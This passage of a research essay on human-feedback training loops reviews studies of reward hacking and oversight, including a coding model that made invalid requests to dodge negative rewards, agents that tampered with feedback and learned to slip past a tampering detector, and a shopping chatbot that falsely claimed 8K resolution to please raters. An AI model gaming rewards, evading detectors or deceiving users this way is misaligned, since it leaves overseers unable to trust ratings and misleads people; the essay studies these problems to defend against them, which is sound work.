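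*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a commercial coding model that learned to avoid negative rewards. The model, from the software company Cursor, trains on users' reactions, with new versions as often as every five hours. The team originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

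The model later learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. In both cases, avoiding a grade brought an immediate benefit, so the model could learn to do it without accounting for any future evaluator. Unflagged summaries are different because the learned model of human judgment still scores them, so avoiding raters helps the agent only if that score is too high.

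### Letting a coin decide

Developers can take the decision to consult people away from the agent. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog about controlling AI, proposes the following procedure:

1. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 flips.
2. If the coin comes up heads, a person reviews the decision and gives feedback, possibly long afterward.
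3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and uses that prediction to decide what to do.

A system that makes a million decisions a day would send about ten of them to people, who could spend hours on each. Christiano argues against lowering the probability of human review to zero, because reviewers need practice and the predictor needs training data, particularly if it doesn't already understand people well.

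The system must not be able to predict the coin. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the selection should happen after the system has produced its output. The outputs people rate then can't differ noticeably from the ones they don't, so a system that does well on the rated outputs should do equally well on the rest, apart from sampling error. The system no longer gains by staying below a threshold, because the coin decides which outputs are rated.

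Random consultation is good at finding common problems. If the misleading table appears in 29% of trial summaries, as it did after retraining, a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one summary with the table.

When outputs are chosen at random, raters rarely see unusual ones. Suppose one summary in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose. Ten million summaries would include about 1,000 of these, but choosing 0.001% of all summaries at random would give raters only about 100. The chance that at least one of the 100 recommends a dangerous dose is about 1%. A developer would need about 30,000 random ratings to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A good detector could flag most of the 1,000 immediately, so random ratings work best alongside ratings of flagged summaries.

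Choosing outputs at random also doesn't stop the agent from influencing the answers, because people still judge what it wrote. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes a stricter arrangement, in which people answer the question themselves before anyone sees the system's output, and training penalizes any difference between the two answers. For summaries, a person would read the report and write a summary from scratch. A misleading table in the system's summary couldn't affect what that person wrote, but writing a summary is much slower than comparing two finished ones. The arrangement also rewards resemblance to what people already write, so a useful new kind of table might score poorly.

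### Rating one action while taking another

An agent's actions can affect how people rate it. A household robot might learn that cooking its owner's favorite meal improves the ratings for everything else it does that day. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action people rate. In each state, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the feedback.

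Suppose a supervisor rates doing the assigned job at 1 and pressing a button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next feedback the agent receives. With ordinary feedback, the job earns 1 and the button earns 10, so the agent learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and takes each action half the time. Whatever the question is about, the button adds an average of 5 to the answer. Answers about the job average 6 and those about the button average 5, so training favors the job.

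If $\delta(k)$ is the supervisor's real approval and $c$ is the amount the agent's action adds to it, the average training update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so training can't raise all of them at once. Adding $c$ therefore has no effect on average. We can separate the two expectations in the second term only because $a$ and $k$ are independent.

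Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world described in *REALab* (2020), which assumes that an agent can influence any feedback mechanism. The agent had to collect apples. The distance between two blocks represented its feedback, so it could tamper with the feedback by moving the blocks. A trained network supplied the approval in place of human supervisors.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
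|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately sampled action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbed the blocks when it had nothing to gain, and decoupled approval matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came before decoupling was added, from scoring each action by the supervisor's approval alone instead of by total future reward. This removed the agent's reason to look for chances to tamper. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling lowered the rate from 26% to 12%. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

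An agent penalized by a detector can learn to evade it, which matters for any loop that penalizes unfamiliar outputs. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had been trained without the penalty. But the agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Pessimistic scoring likewise immediately rewards the policy for writing outputs that keep detector scores low.

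The theorem for decoupled approval assumes that an action changes the feedback for every question by the same amount. This is true of a flattering message that makes a rater more generous about everything, but not of a "self-aggrandizing" action, which raises the feedback only for questions about itself. A misleading table is self-aggrandizing in this sense because raters overrate it wherever it came from. Decoupling also leaves a detector's threshold in place, and the policy still determines how many sampled outputs exceed it. And supervisors may find it harder to judge an action nobody took, since they have to imagine its results.

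### Why ordinary training gives no reward for steering

In most versions of the loop, an agent gets no reward for influencing the next human model, because its training signal comes only from the current one.

A policy trained on one round's scores would gain from neither of the strategies above. It would use ten statistics, because that scores 2.4 rather than 2.3, and this would expose the error to raters. It would also write the ordinary summary, which scores 1.6, instead of the misleading table, which scores 1.4. Refitting the human model more often doesn't change this as long as each update uses only the current scores.

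In the discussion below Dai's post, Christiano writes that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to maximizing reward within an episode. An episode is the stretch of behavior that training scores as a unit, such as one summary. *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If training responds only to what happens within ten minutes of an action, a model that ignores everything later faces no pressure to change. By this definition, next week's ratings are outside the incentivized episode of a summary scored today.

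This is a strong objection to treating the career example as a description of ordinary RLHF. The child gains by choosing which parent to ask because its reward depends on the parent's answer. A policy scored by a fixed human model doesn't gain this way, because its reward is set before anyone asks a human rater.

### What would create the incentive

Training the agent on its total score over several rounds would directly create an incentive to steer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who would rate his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. That exposure would make him a believer who rates each later one at 100. Over ten steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories earns $-100+9\times100=800$ by his ratings at the time. If the total covers more than two steps, always showing him conspiracy theories is the policy that maximizes it. Shortening the period can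 remove this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues warn that it can create others.

Developers might have good reasons to choose a longer-term objective. For example, a personal assistant that people use for months should be trained for more than the next reply. But if its training reward is the sum of the user's ratings over those months, one way to increase the reward is to change how the user rates things.

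Selection can have the same effect even if each policy trains only on immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" when the learning algorithm does not lead the system to adopt a behavior that would improve its performance. They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point now but subtracts a full point on the next step, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. An agent trained only on its current reward should defect.

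Ordinary policy training almost always produced defection, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Learners that cooperated had better results by the time they were compared, so selection favored cooperation even though each learner's own training did not.

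Developers could introduce this kind of selection into the rating loop by accident. Suppose a company runs ten copies of the loop for five rounds and keeps the policy that scores highest on the human model from its own copy. Some policies may score well because earlier outputs in their copy drew ratings that made the human model more lenient. Restarting each policy from the original every round, as Wolf and colleagues did, would weaken this effect, because the new policy inherits the human model but not the behavior that shaped it.

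Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This greatly reduced cooperation in the simple game, but it did not work well in a simulation of news recommendations. In that simulation, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in the simulated users' interests.

An algorithm can also fail without any outer selection. When Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, the agents in three of five runs kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, even though future rewards had no weight. The agents usually repeated their last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the benefits of having cooperated before, and the algorithm credited those benefits to the current move. Whether training makes an agent disregard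 future rewards therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the stated objective. These agents were very simple and faced no human raters, so the results don't show how often a language model would learn to steer queries.

Training could also produce a policy that optimizes for later rounds even if nothing rewarded this. In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger argues that such policies may be simpler or easier for training to find, and that an agent used to planning ahead within an episode may keep doing so past its end. In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, the patterns of reasoning a trained AI develops likewise depend partly on how likely each was to begin with and partly on what training selects for. Dai replies to Hubinger that training should remove this tendency to optimize for later rounds, since sacrificing current reward for later reward lowers the score that training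 optimizes.

The strength of that pressure depends on how much steering lowers the score. In the examples above, avoiding the threshold lowers the score by 0.1 points per summary and prompting the useful question lowers it by 0.2, so training discourages both. If two summaries have the same score and only one would be flagged, training on the current scores does not discourage the policy from choosing the unflagged one.

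## Protecting the ratings of flagged outputs

Random selection and decoupled approval reduce an agent's influence over which questions people answer, but a rater who sees a misleading table may still approve it. Developers can make that mistake less likely by changing who rates flagged outputs and what raters see, and they can limit its effects by changing how the loop uses an approval.

### More time, better tools and expert raters

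Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, suggest that tired raters may fall back on the rule that longer outputs are better, which the human model then learns. Giving raters more time can reduce haste, but it doesn't ensure that they catch errors. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people missed most of the critical errors even with no time limit.

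Raters checking a summary of a trial need the trial report as well as more time, because the summary omits the number of patients who dropped out. Expertise also helps, because a statistician knows to look for the number of patients who started.

Paying raters more for accuracy may not make them much more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. On difficult sentences, doubling the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right raised accuracy only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice appeared to help more. Across all the sentences, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave of the study to 82.7% in the third, which drew on the same pool of people. But practice may help less on new kinds of output.

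Experts are expensive, so developers might save them for suspicious outputs. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduced a way to do this with a lie detector, a probe of the kind that Wen and colleagues tried. If the detector flags a response, an expensive and reliable rater judges it, and otherwise a cheap rater does. When the detector missed more lies during labeling, the trained policy lied more.

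*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) tested the scheme on models with up to 405 billion parameters. A program simulated both raters. The cheap rater preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, and the reliable rater preferred a flagged lie 12% of the time. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 14% for the largest.

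The scheme worked badly when the detector's training data differed from the responses it had to check, because the detector then flagged too many truthful responses. This is a serious problem for novel outputs, which by definition differ from earlier data. The experiment also simulated the reliable rater, so it doesn't measure how often a real expert would recognize a misleading output.

### Choosing the rater as well as the question

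Developers can also choose which person answers each query. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give each rater a reliability $\beta$. If one output is better than another by $\Delta$ points, the chance that the rater picks the better one is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

When $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Before each query, a program calculates whose answer should bring the learned scores closest to the true ones.

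A less reliable rater is sometimes the better choice. Suppose a developer knows that summary A is better than B but not whether the difference is 0.5 points or 2. A rater with a $\beta$ of 10 picks A more than 99% of the time in either case, so the developer learns almost nothing about the size of the difference. A less reliable rater, with a $\beta$ of 1, picks A 62% of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so the developer can tell the two cases apart with a few dozen answers.

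Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated comparisons of restaurants, with 21 raters whose reliability ranged from 0 to 4. The method learned more accurate scores than one that always queried the most reliable rater. It tended to query reliable raters first, to learn which restaurants were better, and less reliable raters later, to learn by how much.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues added a price for asking each rater and let the program choose when to ask. In a simulated task of recommending research papers, the program earned more reward by choosing a specific rater than by asking one at random. When it picked raters at random, it typically failed to find the best source of papers.

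Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate a rater's reliability from a pair whose better member is known. If the rater picks the worse one with probability $P$, the estimate is $\ln(1/P-1)$, up to a scale factor shared by all raters. A rater who is wrong 10% of the time gets 2.2, and one who is wrong 30% of the time gets 0.85.

Choosing raters this way helps with carelessness and uneven skill, but both methods assume that errors are random. The model requires $\beta$ to be positive, which means that a rater picks the better output more often than not. If a rater picks a misleading table over a better one 60% of the time, the estimate of $\beta$ is −0.41. In the loop nobody knows the right answer, so the program would count those picks as evidence that the misleading table is better.

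Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic bias, and suggest letting a rater's reliability vary with the situation. Developers could measure that reliability by planting outputs with known flaws among the queries. They could then send summaries of drug trials to the raters who notice missing patients. But this would only test for flaws the developers already know about.

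### Showing raters evidence or a critique

An AI assistant can supply facts that raters lack, but raters may defer to it when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of people. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdicts on these sentences were right 60.5% of the time.

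| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the fact-checker was right | When the fact-checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. Showing raters only the evidence helped them when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than with no assistance.

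An assistant is likely to make more mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, so showing raters its verdict on them is risky. For the drug trial table, it could instead quote the line of the report with the number of patients enrolled and let the rater draw the conclusion. The assistant still has to find that line, and an assistant that comes from the same model as the policy may overlook the same facts.

The benefit also faded as raters gained practice. In the third wave, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues also showed raters two opposing arguments, which resulted in 64.9% accuracy, not significantly different from no assistance. However, they had not trained the fact-checker to argue both sides, and raters had far more text to read.

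Raters who share a critique may also agree because of the critique rather than the output's merits. In a feasibility study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people worked from the same AI-written critique and gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish that the shared critique narrowed the spread, but if it did, sharing critiques would make raters' errors more correlated.

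### Dividing the work between people and an AI rater

Another option is to let an AI rater decide the cases it handles well and give people the rest. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted the verdict. Otherwise they used a majority vote of human raters.

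| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Fact-checker alone | 87.7% |
| Fact-checker when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same division, with evidence shown to the people | 91.3% |

The division worked because people did better than the fact-checker on the 280 uncertain sentences (71.3% against 60.5%). It also left people with only 15% of the sentences, so a developer could give them more time on each. Some of the final gain may come from practice, because Jain and colleagues opened that part of the study to earlier participants. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so it might do worse on new ones.

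The weakness of this division is that no person would review the fact-checker's confident mistakes. The published figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes in total, about 125 of them above the threshold. Even perfect human ratings of the sentences below the threshold would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

Routing uncertain outputs to a language-model judge has the same weakness, and training can make it worse if the policy learns to write outputs that the judge confidently approves. Developers could therefore send novel outputs to people even when the judge is confident. They could also recheck any output on which a person and the judge disagree, which helps if the two make different mistakes.

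### Ratings that state reasons

If a rater only picks one of two summaries, a developer can't tell what the rater checked. If the rater adds that the table in the summary they chose has exact figures, the developer can see that the rater may have approved it for its appearance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used written human critiques to train generative reward models, which critique two responses in writing before choosing one. Such a model can make the right choice for a bad reason, since guessing is right half the time. The researchers compared models' critiques with people's and found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

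Wang and colleagues' training method gives a reward model 1 point for the right choice and a bonus if the main points of its critique match those of the human critique. Human critiques are expensive, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for comparisons without one. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 61.6% without the bonus. The seven published scores with the bonus average 63.4%, although the paper gives the average as 64.8%. The effect on a policy was larger. On average, four language models used as judges preferred the policy trained with the bonus in 52.3% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 39.4%.

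Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, get more out of each critique. They used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a choice. One model learns from the human critiques to write a checklist of points that a good critique should cover, and another checks the reward model's critique against it. If the critique gets $m$ points right, leaves out $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its score is

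$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.67. The method beat Wang and colleagues' method on all seven benchmarks in its tests.

Neither method protects against a wrong human choice, because both give a reward model a score of zero if its choice differs from the rater's, however good its critique. If raters approved the misleading table, a reward model that rejected it because of the missing patients would score zero.

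Written reasons are still useful for finding mistakes later. Once a developer learns that some tables leave out patients, a program can find old approvals whose reasons never mention dropouts and send those outputs to be rated again.

### Letting raters say they cannot judge

Raters who must either approve or reject an output will guess when they lack information. In the earlier worked example, raters approved 630 good flagged outputs and 180 bad ones, so 22% of approvals were wrong. Suppose they could answer "cannot judge" instead, and did so for a fifth of those good outputs and half of the bad ones. That would leave 504 correct approvals and 90 wrong ones, reducing the share of wrong approvals to 15%. If raters were equally unsure about both kinds, the share would stay at 22%. The option doesn't prevent wrong approvals when an output misleads raters without making them doubtful.

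Pay affects how often raters say they cannot judge an output. Jain and colleagues offered raters the option "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer. A developer could instead give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "cannot judge" and −3 for a wrong one. On average, a rater then gains from answering only if their chance of being right is above 75%. Scoring answers this way requires some outputs whose true quality the developer already knows.

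The loop must not record "cannot judge" as a tie, because that would train the human model to rate the two outputs as equally good and lower its uncertainty. An output that nobody can judge should stay uncertain and go to a rater with more time or better sources. It should also keep its penalty, or the policy could gain by writing outputs too confusing to rate, much as Cursor's coding model gained by making invalid requests.

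### Keeping the penalty until someone confirms the approval

Under pessimistic scoring, 24 mistaken ratings were enough to raise the table that left out patients above an ordinary summary, because the ratings cut the table's uncertainty from 1.0 to 0.2. A developer can prevent this by keeping the uncertainty at 1.0 until a separate, slower check confirms the raters' approval. Rejections can take effect immediately.

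A milder version makes an allowance for mistakes that raters share. The refit formula treats the average of $n$ ratings as having an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$, which shrinks toward zero as ratings accumulate. Adding a fixed variance $\tau^2$ for shared error gives

$$s_{\text{new}}^2=\left(\frac{1}{s^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2/n+\tau^2}\right)^{-1}$$

With $\tau$ at 1.5, the 24 ratings lower the uncertainty only to 0.83, so the table scores 1.57, just below the ordinary summary's 1.6. A million more ratings of the same kind would still leave the uncertainty at 0.83. Ratings from people who have read the trial report could lower it further, because they would have a smaller shared error.

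Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a stricter rule that gives every flagged response a negative reward without review. When the lie detector caught nearly all lies, this worked about as well as sending flagged responses to the reliable rater. When the detector missed more lies, the results varied widely between runs.

A novelty detector flags good new outputs as well as bad ones, unlike a lie detector, which is supposed to flag only bad responses. In the worked example, delaying every approval would hold back 630 good outputs to stop 180 bad ones. The delay is worthwhile only if a bad output does enough harm or the confirming check comes soon.

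### Auditing a share of the approvals

Developers usually don't have the resources to check every approval slowly, but they can give a random sample to a second group of raters who have more time and the original sources. Suppose the first group has approved 800 outputs and 20% of those approvals are wrong. If the second group checks 5% of the approvals, it will review 40 and should find about 8 errors, though chance alone could make the number anything from 3 to 13.

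Correcting those 8 leaves about 152 errors in the data, so the audit is useful mainly for estimating the error rate and finding patterns. If 5 of the 8 errors are tables that leave out patients, the developer can find every similar table among the 800 and have them all rated again. An audit could also show how large $\tau$ should be. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to handle a known bias, which are to correct for it or to avoid situations where it is extreme. For example, if auditors score tables that leave out patients 1.5 points lower than raters do, the developer could correct for this by subtracting 1.5 from the raters' scores.

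A 5% audit often misses rare problems. If only 8 of the 800 approvals have a particular flaw, the sample has a 34% chance of including at least one of them. Developers can improve the odds by checking more of the approvals that will affect the policy most, such as those for a style it is about to adopt. The audit should also include random outputs, because the detector stops flagging a style once raters have approved it.

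The estimate of 8 errors assumes that auditors recognize every mistake. If they miss half of the mistakes that the raters missed, they find about 4, and the developer concludes that 10% of approvals are wrong when the true figure is 20%. Auditors should therefore have more information than the raters had, and they should not see the first verdict, which might influence theirs.

### Waiting for outcomes

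Later events sometimes show whether an output was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot saw the price and features of three products, and the shopper had to rely on its advice. A shopper who bought nothing got a payoff of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. For a suitable purchase, the payoff was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

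In the first version of training, a language model playing the shopper rated the chatbot right after the conversation. Satisfaction ratings rose during training while the average payoff fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when none of the three did.

In the second version, the simulated shopper learned something about the result of the purchase before giving a rating. Satisfaction and payoff then rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K. In an online study with real people, the chatbot trained this way also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

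The method works because the chatbot's claims can't change whether the television has 8K resolution. Training used simulated outcomes, and Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as what the chatbot said doesn't affect those outcomes. The method addresses both persuasion and missing information.

Shopping is a favorable case, however, because the buyer soon finds out whether the product has the feature. A misleading summary of a drug trial might influence a prescription whose effects take years to appear, and the doctor might never connect them to the summary. Simulating the outcome would require a program that already has the information the summary left out.

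### When an output misleads every available rater

Suppose a table misleads every rater, expert and auditor the developer can hire. Choosing different people or giving them more time with the same materials doesn't help. Nobody has doubts, so nobody answers "cannot judge". Raters who write down their reasons give mistaken ones, and an audit makes things worse by confirming the approval.

New evidence, such as the number of patients who enrolled, can still change raters' minds. But someone has to think to look for that number, or the assistant has to find it unprompted. An AI rater whose errors differ from people's may also flag something they overlook, but this helps only if developers investigate the disagreement instead of siding with the majority.

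A lie detector uses the policy's internal activity, so it might flag a response that looks fine to everyone. But developers need known lies to train it, and a policy can write a misleading table without representing anything in it as false. Wen and colleagues' probe, for example, did little better than guessing.

Outcomes still help if the harm eventually becomes visible. Until then, the uncertainty penalty can keep the table rare, as long as only an outcome can lift it. If human approval can lift it too, the penalty disappears as soon as the misled auditors approve the table. A developer could also limit the harm by letting the policy use the new table in only 1% of summaries, but it would then take longer to collect enough outcomes to judge the table.

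If the harm never becomes visible, the penalty is the only one of these protections that reliably helps, but it also blocks honest tables. The developer must then choose between giving up a useful kind of output and accepting errors that nobody can count.
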